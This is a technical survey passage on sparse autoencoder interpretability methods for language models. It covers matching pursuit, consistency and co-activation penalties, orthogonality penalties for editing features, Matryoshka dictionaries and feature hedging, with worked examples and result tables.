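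Real vocabularies have more tokens than the model has dimensions, so whitening can't make all the vectors orthogonal. But random directions in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so most made-up categories should satisfy the relation approximately. Golechha and colleagues confirmed this by running the original code on categories of random objects, which showed the same pattern as the animals. An untrained unembedding matrix also showed this pattern. The vectors for joy were also orthogonal to those for sadness, although one would expect opposite emotions to point in opposite directions.

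These controls show that the orthogonality would appear whether or not the model organised its concepts this way. It is therefore weak evidence for the reply, although the controls do not refute the proposed geometry. Even if the result were sound, it would be hard to transfer to SAEs, because most SAEs work on the residual stream in the middle of the model, where an orthogonality penalty uses ordinary cosines without whitening.

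### Matching pursuit

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, turned Park's relations into a condition on dictionaries. They call a dictionary conditionally orthogonal if

$$d_i \cdot d_j = 0 \quad \text{whenever latents } i \text{ and } j \text{ belong to different levels of the hierarchy}$$

Latents on the same level may overlap freely. In the animal example, the "animal" latent must be orthogonal to the dog-specific and cat-specific latents, but those two may be similar to each other.

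No term in their loss enforces the condition. They replaced the encoder with matching pursuit, an older algorithm that chooses latents one at a time from whatever remains to be explained. The resulting MP-SAE encodes an activation *x* as follows:

1. Subtract the decoder bias from *x*. Call the result the residual, *r*.
2. Compute the product *d*<sub>i</sub> · *r* for every decoder direction, and choose the latent with the highest product.
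3. Add that product to the latent's activation value.
4. Subtract the latent's contribution from *r*.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

The activation (3, 4.5) has products of 3, 4.5 and 5.4 with the earlier dictionary's directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The algorithm therefore chooses latent 3, which leaves a residual of (−0.24, 0.18). The products with this residual are −0.24, 0.18 and 0, with a zero for latent 3 because step 4 removed everything along its direction. The algorithm then chooses latent 2, which has the largest product, and the squared error falls from 0.09 to 0.058.

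Matching pursuit handles similar directions better than an ordinary encoder does. If the input is "dog", an encoder that uses the decoder directions as its weights computes 1 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat", and something has to suppress the second value. Matching pursuit subtracts "dog" first, which leaves nothing for "cat" to match.

The example also shows two weaknesses. The algorithm first chose the blended "red square" latent because it matched the input best, so the algorithm does not rule out composition. It is also greedy, so it never revises an earlier choice. Latents 2 and 3 could have reproduced the input exactly at values of 0.5 and 5, but latent 3 stayed at 5.4. After the second step, the residual is orthogonal to latent 2 but no longer to latent 3. However, Costa and colleagues report that in trained MP-SAEs the residual is often nearly orthogonal to all the earlier choices.

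Each step reduces the squared error by the square of the chosen product, so adding steps never makes reconstruction worse. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a companion paper, restates this guarantee from the older literature and confirms that the error falls steadily in trained MP-SAEs. A user can therefore change the number of active latents after training. Doing this can make a TopK SAE worse, because its decoder has adapted to one *k*.

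Costa's team first tested the MP-SAE on synthetic data with 20 features: 11 parents, three of which had three children each. ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs absorbed the parents into the children's latents. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but gave siblings negative similarities that the true features did not have. Only the MP-SAE recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity within them, but it also failed when siblings became very similar. The test favoured the MP-SAE because the data satisfied conditional orthogonality by construction, and the MP-SAE was built for that property.

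On four vision models, the MP-SAE explained more variance than the other SAEs at the same sparsity, but its dictionaries were less orthogonal. The researchers measured this with the Babel function, which gives the largest total overlap that any latent has with *r* others. In the three-latent dictionary with *r* = 2, its value is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. The MP-SAE's value was higher than that of standard SAEs over the whole dictionary but lower among latents active on the same input.

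Results on language models are less favourable. *Beyond SAEs* trained MP-SAEs with 12,288 latents on Pythia-160M and counted about 4,800 as near-duplicates, compared with about 50 in a TopK SAE with 64 active latents. The MP-SAE explained 98% of the variance, against 94% for TopK, but the activation values of matched latents had an average correlation of 0.41 across training runs, against 0.65 for TopK. The algorithm prevents an SAE from using two copies of a direction for the same content, but the dictionary can still store both. The algorithm is also slow, because every step compares the residual with the whole dictionary. With 128 steps, encoding a token took about 80 times as long as with TopK.

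### C²R and consistency across inputs

Jin and colleagues keep the ordinary encoder and change the penalty. They attribute absorption to L1 and TopK acting on each input separately. Their alternative, C²R (cross-sample consistency regularization), uses each latent's activations across a whole batch. Let *Z*<sub>i</sub> be the list of latent *i*'s activations on all inputs in the batch, and let ‖*Z*<sub>i</sub>‖ be its length, the square root of the sum of the squared values.

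Chanin's toy model shows why this helps. In 100 inputs, the parent feature occurs 25 times, and the child occurs in five of those. All strengths are 1.

| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 25 + 5 = 30 | 20 + 7.07 = 27.07 |
| Sum of lengths | 5 + 2.24 = 7.24 | 4.47 + 3.16 = 7.63 |

L1 favours absorption, while the sum of lengths favours separate latents. When a latent is already active on many inputs, activating it on a few more adds little to its length, so keeping the parent's latent on adds little to the penalty. For the same reason, splitting a latent increases the penalty. One latent with a value of 1 on 16 inputs has a length of 4, while two latents that divide those inputs equally have lengths that add up to 5.66. The L1 penalty is 16 in both cases.

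The sum of lengths does not favour a perfect separation, however. Suppose that the child's latent takes over a share α of the parent's strength. Let *A* be the sum of the parent's squared strengths on inputs without the child, and *B* the sum of the child's squared strengths. The appendix to *C²R* shows that the sum of lengths rises with α only if

$$\alpha \;\geq\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{A/B} + 1}$$

In the example, *A* is 20 and *B* is 5, so the threshold is 1/3. The sum falls as absorption increases to that threshold, where it reaches its minimum of 7.07. Jin and colleagues measured *A*/*B* in trained SAEs and found a median of about 82, which puts the minimum at an α of 0.10. The condition held in 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked, so minimizing the sum of lengths would usually reduce the existing absorption, but not to zero.

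The complete penalty solves this by multiplying the lengths by a gate that depends on decoder similarity. For a dictionary of *m* latents, where *j*\*(*i*) is latent *i*'s nearest neighbour, it is

$$L_{C^2R} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \rho_i^2\,\big(\lVert Z_i \rVert + \lVert Z_{j^*(i)} \rVert\big), \qquad \rho_i = \max\big(0,\; \cos(d_i, d_{j^*(i)})\big)$$

If the parent's and child's directions are orthogonal, ρ and the penalty are both zero, so the penalty favours full separation. C²R therefore removes the last part of the absorption like OrtSAE does, by pushing directions apart. It also uses OrtSAE's random chunks to search for neighbours.

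Unlike OrtSAE, C²R penalizes latents more heavily when they activate often and strongly. This should protect rare latents whose directions are still changing. The share of dead latents is consistent with this: 4.6% with OrtSAE, 0.9% with C²R and 0.06% with plain BatchTopK.

The method does much less to answer the objection about related concepts. The paper's abstract describes it as "penalizing the co-activation of directionally similar latents", but the penalty uses the sum of two lengths, which is the same whether the latents are active on the same inputs or on different ones. It would strongly push apart latents for "dog" and "cat" if they had a similarity of 0.5 and were very active. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty may suppress distinct features with moderately similar directions.

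The SAEs had 65,536 latents and were trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The results below are averages over five seeds with 100 active latents, and absorption is given with 95% confidence intervals. The KL score measures how well the model's predictions are preserved when the reconstruction replaces the activation, and higher is better.

| SAE | KL score | Nearest-neighbour similarity | Absorption | Latents per first letter |
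|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.962 | 0.333 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 1.10 |
| Matryoshka | 0.960 | 0.187 | 0.036 ± 0.007 | 1.07 |
| OrtSAE | 0.962 | 0.104 | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 1.06 |
| C²R | 0.963 | 0.099 | 0.066 ± 0.019 | 1.04 |

C²R greatly improves on BatchTopK without harming reconstruction. Its advantage over OrtSAE is small, and their absorption intervals overlap. Matryoshka has lower absorption than C²R, although the paper says that C²R's is the best in this comparison. In Llama 3 8B, C²R's absorption of 0.041 was less than half OrtSAE's 0.098, but again slightly above Matryoshka's 0.035. In Qwen3-8B, all the SAEs scored below 0.01, so there was little absorption to remove.

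The ablations give the best evidence that it matters which pairs the penalty applies to. When Jin and colleagues removed the similarity gate, so that the penalty also applied to unrelated latents, the KL score fell from 0.963 to 0.844 and nearest-neighbour similarity rose from 0.10 to 0.43. When they kept the gate but applied the penalty to all pairs instead of nearest neighbours, measured absorption fell to 0.026, less than half of C²R's usual level, but similarity rose to 0.57, far higher than in an ordinary SAE.

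### A penalty on latents active together

*Beyond SAEs* adds the condition that C²R lacks. After solving for an input's sparse code, its method recomputes the chosen latents' values without the L1 penalty to undo the shrinkage. Its penalty applies only to latents that are active on the same input and whose similarity exceeds a margin μ. For each latent *j* active on input *i*, let *s*<sub>ij</sub> be its highest similarity to any other latent active on that input. If *V* is the set of cases in which *s*<sub>ij</sub> is above μ, the penalty is

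$$L_{sim} = \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(i,j)\in V} (s_{ij} - \mu)^2$$

This formula has the same weakness as OrtSAE's: the force separating two directions fades as they become parallel. The actual implementation replaces each squared term with

$$\phi(s) = -\log\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+\delta}\left(\frac{s-\mu}{1-\mu}\right)^2\right]$$

where δ is a small constant that keeps the value finite for exact copies. With a margin of 0.5, for illustration, a pair at 0.8 contributes 0.45 and a pair at 0.99 contributes 3.2. The force grows as the directions approach each other, so this penalty is strongest on near-copies.

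This penalty would rarely affect the "dog" and "cat" latents, because few tokens are about both animals, and a similarity of 0.5 may fall below the margin even when both latents are active. But it would also rarely affect some redundant latents, such as Zhang and Wang's latents for definite articles and possessives, which were rarely active together. It doesn't penalize full absorption either, because the parent's latent is inactive whenever the child's is active.

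This method penalizes near-copies because its solver gives identical directions identical values and so activates them together. In the ablation, which used dictionaries with 12,288 latents and roughly 110 to 130 active, the penalty reduced duplicates from 5,564 to 1 in CLIP, a vision model, and from 3,191 to 0 in Pythia-160M.

The penalty caused little or no real loss of agreement between training runs. The average similarity of matched directions fell from 0.85 to 0.78 in CLIP and from 0.84 to 0.81 in Pythia, but duplicates in the unpenalised dictionaries had made matches easier to find. After the researchers removed latents that were more than 0.6 similar to others from those dictionaries, their agreement was 0.78 in CLIP and 0.79 in Pythia.

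The resulting dictionaries still contain families of related latents. In Pythia-160M, one "baseball" latent from a ReLU SAE corresponded to seven more specific latents, including ones for team names, pitching and field positions. Each had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.79 with the broad latent, and they were rarely active on the same tokens. A uniform penalty would have pushed such latents apart.

Whether that would have been a mistake depends on whether the seven directions are the model's own features. If each has a similarity of 0.75 with a common "baseball" direction and they have nothing else in common, any two of them have a similarity of 0.56. They may be related features of the model. Or the model may have a separate "baseball" feature that the SAE has copied into seven latents instead of giving it its own latent. Dictionary geometry can't distinguish these two cases, and the experiments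 did not test which of these directions the model uses.

The method also took about ten times as long per token as TopK to train the largest Pythia dictionary, mostly because of the solver. The experiments cover only small models, with at most 162 million parameters.

### Stabilising the choice of latents

Another approach leaves the directions alone and tries to make the choice among similar latents more stable. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026), in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that when directions are similar, a small change in the input can change which latents an L1 penalty selects. A simple linear encoder can't learn such an erratic rule, so many latents never become active. Their AEN-SAE (adaptive elastic net) uses the loss

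$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_i w_i\,f_i(x) + \lambda_2 \lVert f(x) \rVert^2$$

The last term, which is squared, makes the choice of activations unique. If two latents have the same direction and their activations must add up to 4, the L1 penalty is the same for (4, 0), (2, 2) and (0, 4). The squared term is 16, 8 and 16, so minimising it gives (2, 2). This stabilises the code by keeping both latents active, but it also makes the code less sparse and can make it harder to interpret.

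In practice, the squared term is weak and makes a difference only for latents that are almost exact copies. For two active latents with a similarity of 0.99, the reconstruction error penalises a shift from one to the other with a curvature of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01. In the experiments on large models, λ<sub>2</sub> was 0.0001, so the squared term adds only 0.0002 to that curvature.

The weights *w*<sub>i</sub> probably matter more. Each depends on a running average of the latent's activity, compared with the average among the most active 5% of latents:

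$$w_i = \left(\frac{\bar{f}_{ref}}{\bar{f}_i}\right)^{0.5}, \quad \text{kept between 0.01 and 10}$$

A latent with a quarter of the reference activity has a weight of 2. Highly active latents therefore get a light penalty, which reduces shrinkage, and rarely active ones get a heavy penalty. Chaudhry and colleagues attribute their results partly to highly active latents getting the stronger penalty, but the formula gives those latents the weaker one.

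Their test at high coherence resembles an extreme version of the animal example. They generated 1,024 directions in 256 dimensions, each a mixture of an individual part *u*<sub>j</sub> and a part *v* common to all:

$$d_j \propto \sqrt{1-\rho}\;u_j + \sqrt{\rho}\;v$$

With ρ = 0.9, any two directions had a similarity of about 0.9. Each input combined 16 of these directions. The table gives the results for this test and for two language models.

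| Data | Target L0 | Dead latents, TopK | Dead latents, AEN-SAE | Explained variance, TopK | Explained variance, AEN-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, ρ = 0.9 | 16 | 97.7% | 40.9% | 0.470 | 0.507 |
| Synthetic, ρ = 0.9 | 32 | 96.5% | 41.0% | 0.547 | 0.665 |
| Pythia-70M | 32 | 13.9% | 1.3% | 0.760 | 0.719 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 88.0% | 55.4% | 0.505 | 0.199 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128 | 80.3% | 39.3% | 0.656 | 0.469 |

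On the synthetic data, the AEN-SAE kept far more latents alive than the TopK SAEs and reconstructed the inputs better. But the TopK SAEs had none of the usual countermeasures against dead latents, and most of a dictionary can die without them. The number of live latents also doesn't show whether they match the 1,024 true directions.

In Llama 3.1 8B, the more even use of latents came with much worse reconstruction. At the sparsest setting, the AEN-SAE explained only 20% of the variance, compared with 51% for TopK. The method also had no consistent effect on overlap. The 90th-percentile coherence rose from 0.33 to 0.63 in Pythia-70M with 32 active latents and fell from 0.44 to 0.22 in Llama with 128. Chaudhry and colleagues count both changes as improvements.

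## Orthogonal dictionaries and edits to single features

Orthogonal directions could also help people edit a language model through its SAE, for instance by turning one latent off and another on. Such an edit should change only the intended concept, but if the latents' directions overlap, it also changes how strongly the activation points along other directions. Researchers call this side effect interference.

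### Two directions at a cosine of 0.5

The reading of an activation *x* along a direction *d*<sub>j</sub> is the product *d*<sub>j</sub> · *x*. Raising latent *i* by an amount α adds α*d*<sub>i</sub> to the activation, so the reading along *d*<sub>j</sub> changes by

$$\alpha\,(d_i \cdot d_j)$$

For directions of length 1, this is α times their cosine similarity. Only readings along orthogonal directions stay the same.

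Suppose a "Jason" latent has the direction (1, 0) and a "Mike" latent has (0.5, 0.87), so their cosine similarity is 0.5. If "Jason" is active at 4 and "Mike" is off, the projections onto the two directions are 4 for Jason and 2 for Mike. Swapping the names by turning "Jason" off and setting "Mike" to 4 changes the projections to 2 and 4, so half of the Jason projection remains. If the directions were orthogonal, the projections would change from 4 and 0 to 0 and 4.

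The leftover reading does no harm if later layers filter out weak signals, such as any below 3. Some overlap may even be useful. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that interference between correlated features can be constructive. Removing such overlap in training could therefore harm a model that relies on it.

### A bound on the average edit

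Miller and colleagues compare an ideal edit, which affects only one feature, with the edit's actual effect on the model's output. They prove an upper bound on how far interference spreads. The bound depends on the dictionary's coherence.

A simple version of the argument assumes that all *m* directions have length 1 and that the output depends on the activation only through its readings along them. It also assumes that the later layers amplify changes by a limited amount, so a change of length *r* in the list of readings moves the output by at most *Lr*, for some constant *L*. The ideal edit changes reading *i* by α and no others. The real edit also changes every other reading *j* by α(*d*<sub>i</sub> · *d*<sub>j</sub>). Squaring these unwanted changes, adding them up and averaging over all the latents that someone might edit gives α²(*m* − 1)*M*, where *M* is the mean squared coherence.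 Therefore

$$\text{root-mean-square output error} \;\leq\; L\,|\alpha|\,\sqrt{(m-1)\,M}$$

Lower average overlap means that less of each edit spills into other readings, and the later layers can magnify the spill only *L* times.

In a large dictionary, however, a penalty has little room to lower this bound. With 65,536 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the square root is 5.33 for random directions and 5.24 at the Welch floor, the lowest average overlap possible. A penalty can therefore lower the bound substantially only if the dictionary starts much less orthogonal than random directions. Like any average over all pairs, the bound barely changes when latents have duplicates, although editing a latent changes its duplicate's reading by the full amount of the edit.

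The bound includes all 65,535 other readings, but only a few latents are active on a given token. If 20 latents with random directions are active, an edit of size 1 changes the other 19 readings by a combined length of about 0.09. Latents that are active together tend to have more similar directions than random ones, so a penalty might help more among them than the bound implies.

### Fitting the model to the dictionary

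Miller and colleagues put a penalised dictionary inside the language model and trained the model to work with it:

1. They took an existing TopK SAE with 65,536 latents for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and continued training it on math problems, with a penalty on similarity between decoder directions.
2. They froze the decoder.
3. They inserted the SAE into the language model and fine-tuned the model on the same kind of problems.

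The third step used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. On four GPUs, training the SAE took about 8 hours and fine-tuning the model another 16.

At each step, the penalty compares 1,024 randomly chosen latents with one another, so it compares any given pair only about once every 4,100 steps, whereas OrtSAE does so about once every eight. The experiments used penalty weights of 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴.

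An ordinary SAE has to fit a fixed model. Here, fine-tuning can teach the later layers to recognise dogs and cats from whatever directions the frozen dictionary provides. This avoids the objection about related concepts but makes Till's reconstruction test uninformative, because the model may perform well after fine-tuning even if its features were not nearly orthogonal to begin with.

### Swapping first names in math problems

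The main tests used GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The penalty had no significant effect on the model's accuracy.

For the editing test, Miller and colleagues found 12 latents that each represented a male first name. They put each of the 12 names into each of 30 problems and swapped it for each of the other 11 by editing the latents, for a total of 3,960 swaps. Wherever the original name appeared, they turned its latent off and set the new name's latent to 200. They then checked which names appeared in the model's written answer, accepting variants such as "Mikey" for "Mike".

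The new name appeared in 74.9% of answers at the strongest penalty and in 62.2% without a penalty. The first version of the paper, which used a partly different set of problems, reported a similar gap, 70.9% against 60.1%. The old name almost never appeared at any penalty strength, so the benefit was in inserting the new name. The results were similar at insertion values of 100, 150 and 300.

This is good evidence that the penalty helped with these edits, but it is weaker than the count of 3,960 swaps suggests. All the swaps reuse the same 12 latents and 30 problems, so a few unusual latents could affect hundreds of them. The ceiling may also be well below 100%, because a correct answer can refer to the person only as "he".

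A smaller experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, with 14,336 latents and 180 examples, gave similar results. The new name appeared more often with each increase in the penalty. In this model, some old names remained after the edit, but significantly fewer did at the two strongest penalties.

In one edit outside the main test, the researchers replaced the "Jerry" latent with one labelled as aquarium capacity or fish population size, and the model wrote about Aquaman. The replacement latent had also responded to "aquafaba", the liquid from cooked chickpeas, so it may represent the string "aqua" more than anything to do with fish. Making latents orthogonal doesn't correct misleading labels, so predicting an edit's effect still depends on knowing what the latent represents.

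### Animals, places and measures of interference

The results were less consistent when the researchers swapped animals and places. At an insertion value of 200, the new animal appeared in 93.4% of answers with the strongest penalty and 90.6% without one, and accuracy on the problems was also higher with the penalty (72.5% against 62.8%). The new place appeared slightly less often with the penalty (56.4% of answers against 60.0%). The researchers point out that solving a problem often doesn't require mentioning where the story takes place.

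The advantage of the more orthogonal dictionary depends on making a fairly strong edit. With the new animal's latent set to only 10, the penalised model did worse. The new animal appeared in 48.7% of its answers, compared with 65.3% without the penalty, and the old animal still appeared in 34.4%, compared with 14.7%.

Miller and colleagues also measured interference more directly. They used ROUGE-L recall to measure how much of the text's wording stays the same after an edit, and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance between two distributions, to measure how much the SAE's latent activity changes. Less interference should raise ROUGE-L recall and lower the divergence.

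| Penalty weight | Animals, shared wording | Animals, change in latents | Places, shared wording | Places, change in latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

Only the shared wording for animals improves with every increase in the penalty. The confidence intervals for no penalty and the strongest penalty are separate only for that measure and for the change in latents for places. If lower coherence reduced interference as directly as the bound suggests, all four measures should have improved more steadily.

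At the strongest penalty, the SAE also used only about two thirds as many latents as it did without the penalty. Miller and colleagues suggest that more orthogonal directions cover the space more efficiently, so the SAE needs fewer of them, but they acknowledge that some latents may have died because of training problems. Having fewer latents might also make names easier to edit, for example if each name is spread over fewer of them. Training a smaller SAE without the penalty would help separate the effect of size from that of orthogonality.

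### Edits that leave the answer unchanged

Replacing Jason with Mike should not change how many pages he reads or how much pizza he eats. The name swaps therefore show that an edit can change a word in the answer while leaving the arithmetic mostly intact, but not that an edit can change a step of the reasoning. A harder test would replace a latent for "twice" with one for "three times" and check whether the answer changed to match.

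All these tests also come from one family of tasks. In a preliminary trial, the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia text. Its prediction loss was comparable to that of a model fine-tuned without an SAE, but the text it generated was often factually wrong, though related to the prompt. The model without an SAE did not have this problem. The researchers suspect that Wikipedia contains more concepts than the dictionary has latents, whereas math problems need far fewer. If so, general use would require much larger dictionaries, which would have less room for orthogonal directions.

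### Separate directions and selective edits

Even if two latents never interfere with each other, editing one of them can change several concepts. Suppose one edit raises positive sentiment by 1 and past tense by 0.5, and another raises past tense by 1. If making both edits raises sentiment by 1 and past tense by 1.5, their effects add up, so the edits don't interact, even though the first one changes both concepts.

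Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, found this pattern in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then tested several kinds of SAE. Most latents were sensitive to only one of these concepts, although a simple classifier generally needed about 10 latents to capture a concept fully. Steering the top latent for a concept often affected other concepts, even though the latents' effects hardly interacted. They conclude that showing two features operate in separate spaces does not prove that editing either one is selective.

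The bound has the same limitation, because it concerns readings along the dictionary's directions, while a person editing the model cares about concepts. The readings match the concepts only if each concept has one latent and the later layers use the dictionary's directions. Fine-tuning might bring the later layers closer to using those directions, but the name swaps don't test this directly.

Evidence from ordinary SAEs on how much overlap matters is also mixed. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) sampled 300 latents from an existing SAE in each of four models, added each latent's decoder direction to the activation, and counted how many latents in a later layer changed noticeably. In GPT-2, latents whose directions were closer to their nearest neighbours' tended to have more side effects (rank correlation 0.47).

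That relationship did not hold in every model. On latents held out from fitting, predictions based only on crowding by neighbouring directions correlated with the number of side effects at 0.43 in GPT-2, 0.17 in Gemma-2-2B and −0.05 in Pythia-70M. In Pythia, the size of a direction's immediate effect on the next-token scores was a much better predictor. Crowding was already lowest in Gemma, the model used for the name swaps, so a penalty has less to improve there. These correlations are among existing latents, so they can't show what would happen if training moved the directions apart.

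### The original model and the adapted one

An SAE that works well inside a fine-tuned model may not describe the original model. How much this matters depends partly on the goal of the fine-tuning. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, had already used LoRA to adapt models to frozen SAEs, but trained each adapted model to match the original model's predictions. On Gemma models, this removed 30 to 55% of the extra prediction loss that inserting an SAE causes. The activations after the SAE also became slightly closer to those of the original model.

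Even so, Chen and colleagues warn that changing the model might be unacceptable for some uses. The concern is greater with the method of Miller and colleagues, who trained the model to predict the text of math solutions without rewarding it for staying close to the original. This is less of a problem for someone who plans to use the adapted version as an easily edited math model, but anyone who wants to know how Gemma-2-2B represented names before fine-tuning would need to test the latents' directions in the unmodified model.

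The paper's claims on this point have also become more modest. The first version presented orthogonality as a way to identify features, based on the classical guarantee of unique sparse codes. That guarantee depends on the least orthogonal pair in the dictionary, which a penalty on random samples of pairs can't control. The abstract of the later version no longer mentions identification and refers instead to "more isolated interventions". Even if the guarantee held, it would only make the codes unique for a given dictionary. Another training run could produce a different dictionary, and the model might adapt to that one just as well.

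## Partitioning latents by level of generality

Similarity penalties don't separate general latents from specific ones, so a specific latent can still take over part of a general latent's role (absorption) if that makes the code sparser. Other designs assign general and specific features to different parts of the dictionary to reduce the benefit of absorption. The best known is the Matryoshka SAE, which had much less absorption than OrtSAE at layer 20 of both Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3 8B.

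### Nested dictionaries

In an ordinary SAE, only the complete dictionary has to reconstruct the activation. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained several dictionaries at once, each containing the one before it, like Russian nesting dolls. The experimenter chooses a set *M* of sizes, the largest of which is the whole dictionary. For each size *m*, the first *m* latents must reconstruct the activation without help from the others:

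$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \Big\lVert x - b_{dec} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i \Big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,L_{aux}$$

Here *L*<sub>aux</sub> is the usual auxiliary loss against dead latents. For Gemma-2-2B, the sizes were 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents contribute to all five reconstructions, while those after the first 30,720 contribute only to the last. BatchTopK selects the active latents once, and each level uses the selected latents that fall within it.

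A small dictionary reconstructs best if its latents are useful on many inputs, so broad features tend to end up in the early positions even though training doesn't specify which features are general.

### "Starts with S" and "short" at two levels

Suppose that "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and the part specific to the word "short" has the direction (0, 1). The activation is then (1, 1) on "short" and (1, 0) on any other S-word. The SAE has one general latent and one specific latent. The inner level contains only the general latent, and the full dictionary contains both. The table gives the losses on the token "short", with an L1 penalty at each level and λ = 0.1.

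| | Separate latents | Full absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the general latent | 1 | 0 |
| Value of the specific latent | 1 | 1.41 |
| Squared error, inner level | 1 | 2 |
| Squared error, full dictionary | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, inner level | 0.10 | 0 |
| L1 penalty, full dictionary | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary loss (full dictionary only) | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Matryoshka loss (both levels) | 1.30 | 2.14 |

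The ordinary loss favours absorption. In the Matryoshka loss, the inner level has to reconstruct "short" without the specific latent, so it reconstructs nothing if the general latent is inactive. The extra error is much larger than the reduction in the sparsity penalty, and λ would have to exceed 0.63 for absorption to give the lower loss. The general latent therefore stays active, and the specific latent does not need to copy its direction.

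BatchTopK has no L1 penalty, but absorption still frees a place among the active latents. However, it also raises the error at every level that contains the general latent but not the specific one. If the general latent is in the innermost of five levels and the specific latent is only in the outermost, four of the five error terms increase.

This protection works only if some level contains the general latent without the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048, no level separates them, and training favors absorption as much as before. Training also gives early positions to the features that reduce squared error most, which need not be the most general. A feature's contribution is roughly its frequency times the square of its strength. Chanin and colleagues measured a similarity of 0.12 between the "short" latent and the letter direction in Gemma-2-2B, which would imply that the word-specific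 part is about eight times as strong as the letter part. The word-specific part would then contribute more than the letter for any word that makes up more than 1/64 (about 1.6%) of S-words.

Bussmann's team also tried drawing new level sizes at random for each batch, so that almost any two latents fall into different levels in some batches. In dictionaries with 16,384 latents, this performed about the same as fixed sizes or slightly worse.

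### Absorption and reconstruction in language models

Bussmann and colleagues first looked at a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer responded to "Lily", because a separate latent did. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had individual latents for "Lily" and "Sue", as well as a latent that responded to female names in general, including those two.

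They then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens. The results below are for SAEs with an average of 40 active latents.

| SAE | Absorption rate | Latents per first letter | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.49 | about 3 | 72% |
| Matryoshka | 0.05 | 1 | 70% |

The reduction was smaller in Jin and colleagues' experiment at the same layer, probably because their SAEs were less sparse.

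The reconstructions explained less variance, but when Bussmann's team put them back into the language model, its predictions were about as good as with BatchTopK, at least at larger L0. Training took about 50% longer.

Composition was also lower in the Matryoshka SAE. In a separate pair of SAEs with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka directions and 55% in the BatchTopK directions. Copying directions could again account for about 25% of the variance in each case, which would make the relative difference in composition larger.

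*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nested losses keep the early latents general but don't guarantee that the same latents reappear in another training run or at another sparsity level.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

Making a small group of latents reconstruct everything creates a different fault. In the table above, the inner level has an error of 1 on "short" even with separate latents, because it has no latent for that word. Training can reduce the error by tilting the level's one latent towards "short".

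Suppose that 20% of S-words are "short". If the general latent points exactly along (1, 0), the average squared error over all S-words is 0.20. If it points along (0.97, 0.23), the error on other S-words rises from 0 to 0.05, but the error on "short" falls from 1 to 0.55, and the average drops to 0.15. For a share *q* of S-words that are "short", the best angle θ away from the true direction satisfies

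$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2q}{1-q}$$

so some tilt is worthwhile however rare "short" is. *Feature Hedging* calls this hedging: an SAE with a latent for one feature but not for a correlated one mixes some of the missing feature into the latent it has. The researchers compare it with absorption.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure towards sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
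| Latents available | One for each feature | One for both features |
| Child's part in the general latent's encoder | Negative | Positive |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

They tested this with two orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with a single latent. The parent feature was present in 25% of inputs, and the child feature in 20% of those. The latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent, in both encoder and decoder, which agrees with the formula (0.23/0.97 = 0.24). A heavier L1 penalty didn't prevent this mixing. The child never occurs without the parent, so adding the child to the encoder doesn't make the latent active any more often.

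Hedging can also occur between features that are correlated but not hierarchical. In an SAE with one latent, the latent tracked one of two features. When the second feature was present in 20% of inputs with the first and 10% of inputs without it, the latent mixed in some of the second feature at a weak L1 penalty but not at a strong one. When these frequencies were reversed, the latent acquired a negative component of the second feature regardless of the penalty. An SAE with two latents recovered both features perfectly in both cases, so too few latents caused the hedging.

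To measure hedging in a language model, the researchers added latents to existing SAEs. If an old latent contains part of a feature that lacked its own latent, giving the feature one should pull that part out. They trained an SAE, added 64 latents, and continued training both the enlarged SAE and an unchanged copy. With δ<sub>i</sub> as the difference between the two versions of old decoder direction *i*, the hedging degree of an SAE with *m* old latents is

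$$h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\lVert P_{new}\,\delta_i\rVert - \lVert P_{rand}\,\delta_i\rVert\Big)$$

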